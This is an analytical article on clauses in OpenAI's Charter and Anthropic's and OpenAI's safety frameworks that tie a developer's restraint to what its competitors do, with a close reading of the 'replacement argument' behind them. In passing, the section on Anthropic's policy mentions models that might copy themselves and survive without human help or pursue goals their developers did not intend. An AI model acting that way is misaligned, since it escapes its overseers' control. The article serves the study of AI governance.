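# Rival-conditioned clauses in AI developers' charters and safety frameworks

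## The replacement argument and the clauses written around it

A rival-conditioned clause is a published provision that makes an AI developer's restraint depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI wrote one in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to assist that project instead. In 2024 and 2025, several companies reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead with weaker ones. Since February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made delay depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. The same argument underlies all of these provisions. People in the industry say that a company that fears a technology should build it anyway, because somebody else will if it doesn't. Developers can write a clause that accepts this argument or one that tries to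 answer it, and the two often differ by only a few words.

### Developers, charters and safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they have also made some promises together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR.

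A charter is a short public statement of the principles a company means to follow. OpenAI's Charter states the company's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter differs from OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, the legal document that fixes the nonprofit's charitable purpose and that state attorneys general can enforce. OpenAI wrote the Charter itself and included no procedure for amending it. The Charter has had some contractual weight, since OpenAI said in 2019 that investors and employees in its new for-profit arm signed agreements putting it first. But in April 2025 former employees, law professors and others warned in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* that if control passed from the nonprofit to a for-profit company, that company could "easily abandon"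 the Charter's commitments, even after announcing that it would honour them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Two months earlier, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations because it included Shanghai AI Lab. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, described the original design as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. That level is called a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's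 thresholds in 2025 was the ability to help people with only a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

The companies can rewrite these frameworks themselves, and often do. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes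 the final decision. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the text.

### The argument in four steps

The replacement argument is the claim that one developer's restraint achieves little, or does harm, because a rival will do the same thing, perhaps less carefully. From the point of view of a developer deciding whether to hold back, it runs like this:

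1. If we hold back, another developer will do the same thing about as soon.
2. That developer will be no more careful than we would have been.
3. So our restraint does not lower the risk.
4. So we should not hold back.

"The same thing" might mean training a model of a certain ability, releasing it, or releasing it without some safeguard. The argument can be sound for one of these and unsound for another.

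Premise 1 is a forecast about competitors. It came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of competing firms, identifies one obstacle to slowing down as each firm's expectation that a rival may press ahead. It also gives a reason to doubt the forecast, since the rival wants to avoid a disaster too, and a firm that pauses alone can benefit from that. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one lab commits to a slower pace, its rivals also slow down if the prize for winning is large enough relative to the stake, and speed up if it is smaller. For N labs, the dividing line is a prize N(N − 2) times the stake, so each additional lab makes speeding up more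 likely. In the baseline case of three labs and a prize three times the stake, a small step back by one lab leaves the others' pace unchanged, but a larger one makes them slow down.

These results come from models of firms, and real firms may behave differently. Still, they show how much premise 1 depends on the words "about as soon". A rival that does not react at all may be a month or a year behind. If it is a year behind, restraint gains a year, and premise 1 is false in the way that matters most.

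In premise 2, the developer compares itself with its competitors, usually on poor information. Williams and colleagues point out that biases may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of others, and that competitive pressure can make this worse.

Even if both premises hold, step 3 also requires the assumption that the danger depends on whether anybody does the thing, not on how many do. That is roughly right for some harms but plainly wrong for others. Williams and colleagues give the example of models that offer bad health advice or assist suicide attempts, where the harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company makes things worse. They think the assumption is weaker still for loss of control over an AI system, because two risky models create two chances of an accident and might interact in ways nobody predicted.

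Step 3 also leaves out the effect that restraint may have on rivals. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. This is the company's own assessment, and publishing a policy is much easier for a competitor than holding back a product, so the example supports only a modest conclusion. But the assumption that competitors' conduct is fixed still needs to be justified.

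The last step, from 3 to 4, assumes that lowering the total risk is the only reason to hold back. Courts do not always accept this. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

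### Three versions

People mean different things by the replacement argument, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

The mildest version of the argument, and exactly the one the four steps give, is that restraint makes no difference. It is weaker than it looks, because if holding back changes nothing, neither does going ahead. The choice then has to rest on cost. Williams and colleagues, putting the companies' case, ask why a company should invest in measures that don't make the world appreciably safer. They suspect that fear of a competitive disadvantage also plays a part, though they found no company that says so in its framework.

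In a stronger version of the argument, the rival is less careful than the developer, so holding back puts the technology in worse hands and raises the risk. This gives the developer a positive reason to go ahead, and can even be a reason to enter a race it might otherwise have stayed out of. The argument then depends on the comparison in premise 2, and the developer making that comparison has an interest in the result.

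Another version of the argument is that a developer that falls behind loses influence over how the technology turns out. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic combined this with the worry that the technology would end up in worse hands. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set everyone's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This version can hold even if premise 1 is false, since a developer could lose its standing even if no rival did the same thing very soon. But it needs evidence that a place at the frontier gives a developer influence over safety, that the developer would use that influence to improve safety, and that easier ways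 of getting it would fail.

### Altman's email to Musk, May 2015

OpenAI began with the version of the replacement argument that says AI would otherwise end up in worse hands. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (YC), emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the letter *Not for Private Gain* reproduces it. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. OpenAI announced its founding that December.

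Compared with the four-step argument, the email claims more and supports it less. It takes premise 1 to an extreme, since if nobody can stop AI, one abstaining company cannot either. But Altman gave no date, and a technology that arrives eventually can still be usefully delayed for a good while. Premise 2 is expressed in the words "other than Google". According to the letter, the founders thought that a commercial company, ultimately answerable to its shareholders, must not be the one to build what might be the most powerful technology ever. Altman gave no evidence that a new project would be more careful, but he proposed a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. The conclusion goes well beyond "we should not hold back", because Altman had no AI laboratory to hold back and was proposing to create another competitor.

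Ten years later, the letter's signatories used the same comparison against OpenAI. They wrote that its recent record was unlikely to convince anyone that humanity would be better off with OpenAI in first place, and they cited reports of hurried safety testing and a broken promise to give 20% of its computing resources to the team working on AGI safety. They also thought the nonprofit structure was the most significant difference between OpenAI and its competitors, and the company was then proposing to give up nonprofit control.

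Altman also wrote in the email that the project would comply with, and "aggressively support", all regulation. This is consistent with the replacement argument, which applies to a company acting alone, because a rule that binds every developer leaves no rival free to take its place. Anthropic used the same reasoning in 2025, when it said that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would also press the US government to regulate.

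### Absolute and marginal risk

The clauses use two measures of risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a developer's systems pose, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk those systems add to the risk other developers' systems already pose.

A tenant in a block of flats is deciding whether to lock the front door after a neighbour has left the back door unlocked. The absolute risk of leaving the front door unlocked is the danger that a burglar will enter through it. The marginal risk is the extra danger this creates, given that the back door is already unlocked. A tenant who cares only about marginal risk will probably leave the front door unlocked. The neighbour can then use that to justify leaving the back door unlocked, so neither has a reason to lock up first.

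A developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a riskier model may add more risk than it thinks. According to Williams and colleagues, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of deliberate misuse unchanged only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

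A company may measure a new model's marginal risk against an ordinary baseline, such as its own previous model, what people could do using tools from an earlier year, or unaided human performance. Using a competitor's model as the baseline is odder. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. But they found at least six companies whose frameworks explicitly or implicitly compare risk with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

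### How to read a clause

Rival-conditioned clauses vary a lot in length and tone, but all have the same components. When a clause is vague about any of them, the developer can more easily use or ignore it at will.

1. The trigger, meaning the event or judgement that brings the clause into effect. A competitor's release of a model is something anyone can observe. How close a competitor is to AGI is an estimate.
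2. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred. Usually this is the developer, which may know little about its competitor's model or safeguards. Some companies add an internal check: GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that when Anthropic goes ahead partly on the strength of a marginal risk assessment, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval.
3. What follows. A developer may have to do something, or may merely be free to do it, and "might" and "could" are common words in these texts.
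4. Whether restraint rises or falls as a result.
5. Limits on use, such as a duty to announce the change publicly, to consult a government, or to stay more careful than the competitor in question.

The kinds of clause differ mainly in what follows and in which direction restraint moves:

- A stop-and-assist clause, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, commits a developer to drop out of the race and help a careful rival that shares its values and is about to reach AGI first.
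- A relaxation clause lets a developer lower its required safeguards when a rival acts without comparable ones.
- A matching clause obliges a developer to meet or exceed the safety measures of its rivals.
- A lead condition is a provision under which a developer delays only while it believes it is well ahead of its rivals.

A unilateral commitment is the opposite of all four. It holds whatever competitors do, but only until the developer revises the document. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no provision for weighing risk against competitors' models, but the second, from April 2025, has a section on doing so.

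## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and assist

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit with no investors. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, recalled in a podcast interview a year later that OpenAI's leaders had realised around 2017 that AGI would cost many billions of dollars, more than a nonprofit could raise. Before choosing a legal structure that would let them raise that much, they wanted to agree on what the organisation stood for, and they spent about a year on the Charter. The promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it therefore came out of the same discussions as the plan to raise the money OpenAI needed to compete.

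In The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained why OpenAI wanted a charter. He said a new lab could copy well-established norms for doing strong technical work, but there was little precedent for an organisation trying to make the long-term effects of AI go well. He added that OpenAI had worked with other institutions so that the principles would also feel right to people outside OpenAI. OpenAI did not name those institutions in the Charter.

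On 18 April 2018, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached the Charter's full text to his evidence to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, said the Charter "governs" how OpenAI approaches its mission. He hoped other companies would follow, and said it should become easier and more acceptable for private companies to commit publicly to such standards. He thought norms the field had agreed on could later serve as templates for law. That December, Altman said in an interview, which *Not for Private Gain* later quoted, that OpenAI had made the Charter public so that the public would hold it to account.

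### The wording of the trigger

The stop-and-assist clause appears under the heading "Long-term safety". OpenAI first expresses concern that the late stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. It then commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project" if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". Almost every phrase in this commitment requires a judgement, and OpenAI is nearly always the one that makes it.

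OpenAI defined neither "value-aligned" nor "safety-conscious". Brockman came closest to defining them in the 2019 interview, when he said OpenAI would be content for someone else to build AGI if that group was trying to fulfil OpenAI's mission and did not lock up the benefits in one company or one set of people. On this reading, "value-aligned" is about who gains from AGI, and "safety-conscious" is about how carefully the project works. A cautious company might still build AGI mainly for its shareholders, and an idealistic one might be careless. Evidence about values would include ownership, limits on profit and legal duties. Evidence about care would include test results, the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety, and any record of holding a product back. Outsiders can see only some of this, and in 2018 no developer had yet published a safety framework that anyone could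 check its conduct against.

The phrase is broader than it looks. A "project" could be a university group or a government programme as well as a company. The rival must be careful but need not be more careful than OpenAI, so OpenAI could owe help to such a rival even if it thought itself the most responsible developer in the field.

Deciding whether a project "comes close to building AGI" requires a forecast, and AGI is loosely defined. OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" without saying whether that includes manual work or how anyone would measure it. OpenAI had no timeline of its own in 2018, according to The Next Web. Clark told Congress, in the testimony to which he attached the Charter, that the field lacked many of the basic inputs for measuring AI progress. One of his examples was that companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures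 secret as proprietary data. A lab close to AGI would have at least as much reason for secrecy. Unless it disclosed its work, OpenAI would have to judge from published results, hiring, purchases of computing power and rumors.

"Before we do" can mean simply that the rival is ahead. Brockman read it this way, saying that OpenAI would work with anyone who was further ahead and would not try to leapfrog them. On a stricter reading, the rival must be close to AGI while OpenAI is still some way off. Two labs equally close to AGI would then have no duty to assist each other, although that is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. On either reading, OpenAI has to compare its own unreleased work with a rival's, which it mostly has to guess at. A lab that overrates its own progress may wrongly conclude that the clause has not come into effect.

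OpenAI gave only one number, saying that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which leaves it free to use a different one. Suppose a project that has not yet succeeded has the same chance *p* of succeeding in each year. Its chance of succeeding within two years is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which passes one half when *p* is a little over 29%. Under this trigger, OpenAI may carry on if the yearly chance is 25%, which gives 44% over two years, but has to stop if it is 32%, which gives 54%. It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle such a small disagreement in advance. The outcome would not settle it either, since AGI could arrive in the third year even if the 54% estimate had been reasonable.

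The one-half threshold also works badly when there are several rivals. If four careful projects each had an independent 20% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, but no single project would be near one half. Taken literally, the typical trigger would leave OpenAI free to race all four.

OpenAI left the remaining details to "case-by-case agreements". These need the other project's consent, and for them at least, a signed document would be conclusive evidence. But the other project might refuse, perhaps to keep its secrets from a competitor's staff, and OpenAI did not say what would happen then. Its duty to stop competing might begin when the trigger is met, even if no terms have been agreed. Or it might begin only with the agreement, in which case a slow negotiation could use up much of the two years. The words "we commit"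 favour the first, stricter reading, but a company under commercial pressure would find the second easier to accept.

### What "assist" could mean

On the strongest interpretation of the promise, OpenAI would cease to exist as a separate competitor. When it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors, OpenAI (2019) said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors then received less or nothing. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) described a more limited form of assistance, arguing that OpenAI could offer computing power, talent and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government.

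In the Charter's first years, OpenAI could have helped a rival mainly by providing staff. In March 2019, it said the new company had around 100 people, divided between capabilities, safety and policy. It also expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, which might be the most useful thing it could give a rival in a late-stage race. OpenAI published most of its research in 2018, so a rival could already read it, but OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. As it withheld more research, it would have more to share under the clause.

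Different kinds of help would affect risk differently. Safety researchers and testers could make the other project more careful. Computing power and capabilities staff would bring AGI sooner, which by itself leaves less time for precautions, but they would still be worth giving if they put the careful project far enough ahead of everyone else that it could slow down. OpenAI did not say which kind of help it meant, or whether it or the other project would choose.

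### The pull towards the frontier

Immediately after the clause, OpenAI claims that it must itself be at the cutting edge. This does not strictly contradict the clause, because OpenAI can try to lead until the trigger occurs and then stop. Brockman said that the Charter had almost two paths within it, one in which OpenAI builds AGI and another in which it is fine with someone else doing so, and he admitted that this was weird for a company.

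The promise also matters more when it comes from a lab at the frontier, because a lab without frontier ability would change little if it stopped competing and would have little help to offer.

But the two passages conflict in practice. The better OpenAI does at staying in front, the less likely it is that another project comes close to AGI "before we do" and triggers the promise. If OpenAI needs a place at the frontier to influence how AI turns out, giving up that place is a serious loss, and its leaders will want very good evidence before they do it. They could argue that a merged team would keep its influence inside the winning project, which may be true, but the other project would have to agree. Brockman also said that having a shot at building AGI required the competitive attitude of a start-up, in which everyone thinks about how to out-execute the others. A company that has hired and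 paid people for years to win will find it hard to tell them that another project has won.

### The replacement argument turned round

A company that uses the replacement argument expects someone else to build the technology anyway and concludes that it may as well go ahead. OpenAI accepted the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion for careful rivals. It reasoned that if a careful project is about to build AGI, the world does not need OpenAI to build it too, so OpenAI can let that project take its place.

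OpenAI's continued competition could even do harm, which Brockman explained by comparing AGI to the race to build self-driving cars. Several teams can each see a slower, safer path and a faster one. Each fears losing if it takes the slower path, so they all take the faster one. When the runner-up drops out and helps, the leader no longer has that reason to hurry. In the four-step version of the replacement argument, premise 1 still holds, since another developer will do the same thing about as soon. But step 3, that restraint does not lower the risk, does not follow, because OpenAI's restraint changes how the other developer behaves.

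The promise answers the argument elegantly, but only in part. It works best when there are two contenders. If a third lab is close behind, the leader still has a rival to fear, and OpenAI's withdrawal helps only to the extent that its assistance lengthens the lead.

More seriously, OpenAI's promise does not cover careless rivals. If a lab that OpenAI considers reckless comes close to AGI first, OpenAI is left with its general aim of staying at the cutting edge. The replacement argument still applies in full against such a rival, and this is the case in which people find it most persuasive. OpenAI also decides which rivals count as careless. Judging that the leader is not "safety-conscious" would both release OpenAI from its promise and give it a reason to speed up, so it would be strongly tempted to reach that judgment.

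OpenAI asked for nothing in return either. No other lab had to promise to stand aside if OpenAI came close first, and a project receiving help would not have to accept safety conditions or share its profits unless OpenAI negotiated those terms into the agreement. Brockman called the promise a really important commitment but said it couldn't be one-sided and that other serious players needed to make similar ones.

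No one outside OpenAI has a part in judging whether the clause has been triggered. OpenAI did not promise to review its rivals at set times, publish its estimates, or explain a decision that the clause had not taken effect. Altman wanted the public to hold OpenAI to account, but the public can read only the promise, not the forecasts it depends on.

### Early readings, 2018 to 2022

Early press coverage made the promise seem simpler and broader than it was. The Next Web reported in April 2018 that OpenAI would give up its own work if a competitor seemed about to reach AGI. The report left out the condition that the competitor be careful and share OpenAI's values. Without that condition, OpenAI would have been promising to yield to any competitor, including Google.

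By 2020 journalists were more interested in how OpenAI treated the Charter in daily life. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) relayed a report by Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review*, who had spent three days at the office and found a gap between what the company professed and how it worked in private. The article also quoted Hao as writing that employees' pay was tied to how well they adhered to the Charter. If so, the Charter had some force inside the company. But while pay reviews can reward individuals for acting in the spirit of the Charter, they don't make anyone responsible for noticing when the company as a whole ought to stop competing.

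People worried about AI risk debated the clause. In a forum discussion before the release of GPT-4, one participant cited it as evidence that OpenAI understood the danger of a race. Another thought that stopping at the last minute was much better than nothing, but didn't see why the same worry hadn't changed OpenAI's earlier conduct. This person argued that GPT-3 had shown everyone that large language models worked, which left less time for safety research. They also doubted that OpenAI could know when a project had passed a 50% chance of success within two years. They proposed that the clause instead apply whenever OpenAI would otherwise decide to start racing, since OpenAI can at least know its own intentions. The proposal would cover neck-and-neck labs, but OpenAI would still decide for itself whether the clause applied.

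### Legal standing

As far as public documents show, the Charter was a statement of policy when it was published, separate from the nonprofit's binding Articles of Incorporation. Clark told Congress that it committed the organisation to a set of principles. He was describing how OpenAI meant to behave, and he cited no contract or statute that would require it to do so.

Eleven months later, OpenAI announced that the primary fiduciary obligation of its new for-profit arm was to advance the aims of the Charter. This duty came before its duties to investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That voting rule presumably covers a decision to stop competing, since it could wipe out the investors' returns.

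Investors and employees signed agreements that put the Charter first. These would have protected OpenAI if it kept its promise, because investors had accepted the risk of losing money this way when they signed. The agreements were much less useful to anyone who wanted to force OpenAI to keep the promise. The rival project and the public had signed nothing, and a duty to advance the Charter's "aims" lets directors decide that some other course serves those aims better. *Not for Private Gain* warns that a company free of nonprofit control could drop the clause without any reason connected to the mission. This implies that the nonprofit's directors could drop it too, but that they would need such a reason, which a state attorney general could ask them to explain.

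## Exceptions for reckless rivals in the first safety frameworks, 2023–2024

OpenAI's 2018 promise covered only careful rivals. Anthropic addressed careless ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whether or not competitors paused too, but made an exception for an emergency caused by a reckless actor. In October 2024 it replaced that exception with a much wider one.

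### How an if-then commitment works

The force of an if-then commitment lies in the delay: if a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards it requires, the developer waits.

Anthropic built version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to be able to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by criminals and terrorists. Before anyone used the model, even inside the company, experts had to try and fail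 to get dangerous help from it.

Developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, so Anthropic planned to test during training. It would run tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning level and the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would then still be within the margin at the next, after a fourfold increase.

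If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate. It could resume once the safeguards were in place or, if the test proved too cautious, once it had written new tests and updated the policy. If the model had already surpassed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

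A competitor's progress changes none of this, so Anthropic would have to wait even if a rival released a better model during the pause.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the basic promise but let the company use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if it could not put the full ASL-3 safeguards in place at once. Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, which it thought unlikely.

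### Rivals in version 1.0

Anthropic first dealt with rivals' models in a footnote to version 1.0 about how to set the levels. The company measured risk against what people could already do with tools such as search engines and textbooks, without advanced AI. A model's level could therefore fall if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

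Anthropic needed this footnote because its definition of catastrophic risk covered large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Under that wording, a company could argue that an attacker would have got the same help from a rival's model, so its own model had not caused the devastation. The footnote prevented Anthropic from using this argument to reclassify a dangerous model as safe.

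Anthropic put the exception in its procedure for updating the policy, where it wrote that in an extreme emergency it could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defence.

Anthropic was imagining a case in which its own models would make a large difference by helping to stop the bad actor, so this exception has little to do with the replacement argument. Anthropic would need evidence that its models could help in this way. A commercial competitor that skipped some safety tests would hardly qualify, although "such as" leaves some room for actors other than states.

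### The footnote of October 2024

Anthropic rewrote the exception in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and moved it to a footnote. It kept the same wording in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025).

| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clearly bad actor is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe unless someone stops it, and AI helps with the defence | Another frontier AI actor passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
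| Reason for loosening | Defence against the bad actor | Anthropic's models would add little to the risk |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Anthropic alone |
| Duties | Make the case publicly, as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to act |

The new trigger is much easier to meet. An ordinary competitor could qualify, since the rival doesn't have to be malicious, and being "on track to imminently pass" a threshold is enough even if it has no dangerous model yet. Anthropic would often have to guess at a competitor's unreleased work, as OpenAI would under its Charter, and also at the competitor's safeguards.

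The new reason is almost the full replacement argument. Anthropic wrote that in the situation described, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and so it might lower its safeguards. It treated the small increase as a result of the rival's conduct, when it should be a separate condition to check. The claim is most plausible for weapons, though even there Williams and colleagues doubt that a second dangerous model would add almost no risk.

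The claim is much weaker for Anthropic's other main threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Under version 2.1, Anthropic must explain how it has dealt with the risk that a model at this level pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A rival's carelessness with such a model does not make Anthropic's model safer. Anthropic did not distinguish between the thresholds in the footnote.

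The developer also ended up using two baselines in the same document. To decide whether a model had reached the weapons threshold, it compared the model with the online resources available in 2023, so a rival's newer model could not make the developer's own model look harmless by comparison. But the developer could lower the safeguards that the threshold required because of a rival's model. By version 2.1, the warning about a race to the bottom had been removed.

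The new duties are better than nothing, because a company selling AI would have to admit publicly that AI systems, including its own, posed a serious risk. Its lobbying for regulation might also fix the problem. But Anthropic didn't define "significantly", and it dropped the duty to consult governments first. It set no minimum level of safeguards and didn't promise to restore the old ones if the rival became more careful.

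Anthropic attached the footnote to its rule on policy changes, so lowering the safeguards would presumably count as a policy change. Anthropic would then also need the board's approval and have to publish the new policy before it took effect. On this reading, the footnote gave Anthropic no new power, because it could already amend any part of the policy. In the footnote, Anthropic gave notice of one reason it might do so and accepted some duties if it acted for that reason.

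### Karnofsky's case for conditional commitments

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made much of the public case for if-then commitments. He had a stake in the debate, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. In a 2023 essay he argued that people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could still agree to pause under certain conditions. Someone who doubts that AI will help to build weapons gives up little by promising to stop if it does. Karnofsky hoped this broader consensus would make good, well-enforced regulation easier to get.

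In September 2024, Karnofsky developed the idea of conditional commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He thought that even the most powerful models of the time could not yet pose catastrophic risks to international security, but that their abilities might change quickly and unpredictably. Such commitments would, in his view, let companies and governments prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily. That December, Karnofsky (2024) again described delay as part of such a commitment, to be used "if needed".

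In the September paper he also accepted that voluntary commitments, and even regulation, might be too hard to enforce on everyone. Responsible developers who held back could then lose a high-stakes global race to irresponsible ones. He noted that most ways of reducing AI risk share this problem, apart from racing ahead and hoping for the best. He proposed putting "escape clauses" in early voluntary commitments, so that a company could reserve the right to stop keeping its commitments if someone who wasn't keeping them came close to building more capable models than its own.

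This trigger differs from the one Anthropic adopted a month later, because Karnofsky was worried about losing the lead, while Anthropic's stated concern was how much risk it would add. If a careless company has passed a weapons threshold but is well behind Anthropic overall, Anthropic's footnote could apply, but Karnofsky's clause would not, because nobody is about to overtake. If a company is about to overtake and is careless only in never having signed up to a framework, with good security and strong protections against misuse, Karnofsky's clause could apply, but Anthropic's footnote would not.

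Karnofsky's position makes most sense if voluntary commitments are a temporary step towards law. He accepts the replacement argument for a company acting alone and hopes to answer it later with rules that bind its rivals. Anthropic's duty to lobby the US government fits the same plan. The plan's weakness is that a company may want to use its escape clause before any law exists, and once it has lowered its safeguards, legislators have one fewer example of a developer that kept its promise.

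### Two promises without an exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, has no clause about rivals. OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only models that scored "high" or below. A fast-track procedure for risks that developed suddenly sped up the review without relaxing these limits.

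The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decisions by default, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI called the framework a living document. OpenAI (2025) still gave the same limits on release and development in a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, two months before it replaced the framework.

Read literally, OpenAI's beta framework was the firmer promise of the two. But a company that can rewrite its policy doesn't need an exception to respond to a rival. Without an exception, readers don't know in advance when the company might respond this way, and the company owes no particular explanation if it does.

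The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, contain no exception for rivals either. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. However, the commitments are voluntary, and each company defines its own thresholds. A company could define them in terms of marginal risk, and a rival's careless release would then make more risk tolerable.

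Anthropic wrote in version 2.1 that its policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, but the footnote is hard to reconcile with those commitments. Anthropic described its required safeguards as the measures meant to bring a model's risk to an acceptable level. If it lowered the safeguards because of a rival, it would be deploying a model that was too risky by its own standard, unless it also changed the standard.

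### Where readers would have found the exceptions

Anthropic displayed its promises more prominently than the exceptions to them. In version 1.0, the promise to pause is on the second page, and the emergency exception is on the tenth, under the first of eight procedural commitments. In the executive summary that opens version 2.1, Anthropic describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception is in footnote 17, on page 13. Anthropic didn't mention it in the summary or in the change log, where it listed what it considered the most notable changes in version 2.0.

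Anthropic was more open about the policy being subject to change. In its launch announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and an early iteration. But in version 1.0 it wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, critics accused the company of breaking a promise, and people disagreed about whether the policy had been a unilateral commitment. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic recalled Anthropic employees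 describing the policy to him that way more than a dozen times.

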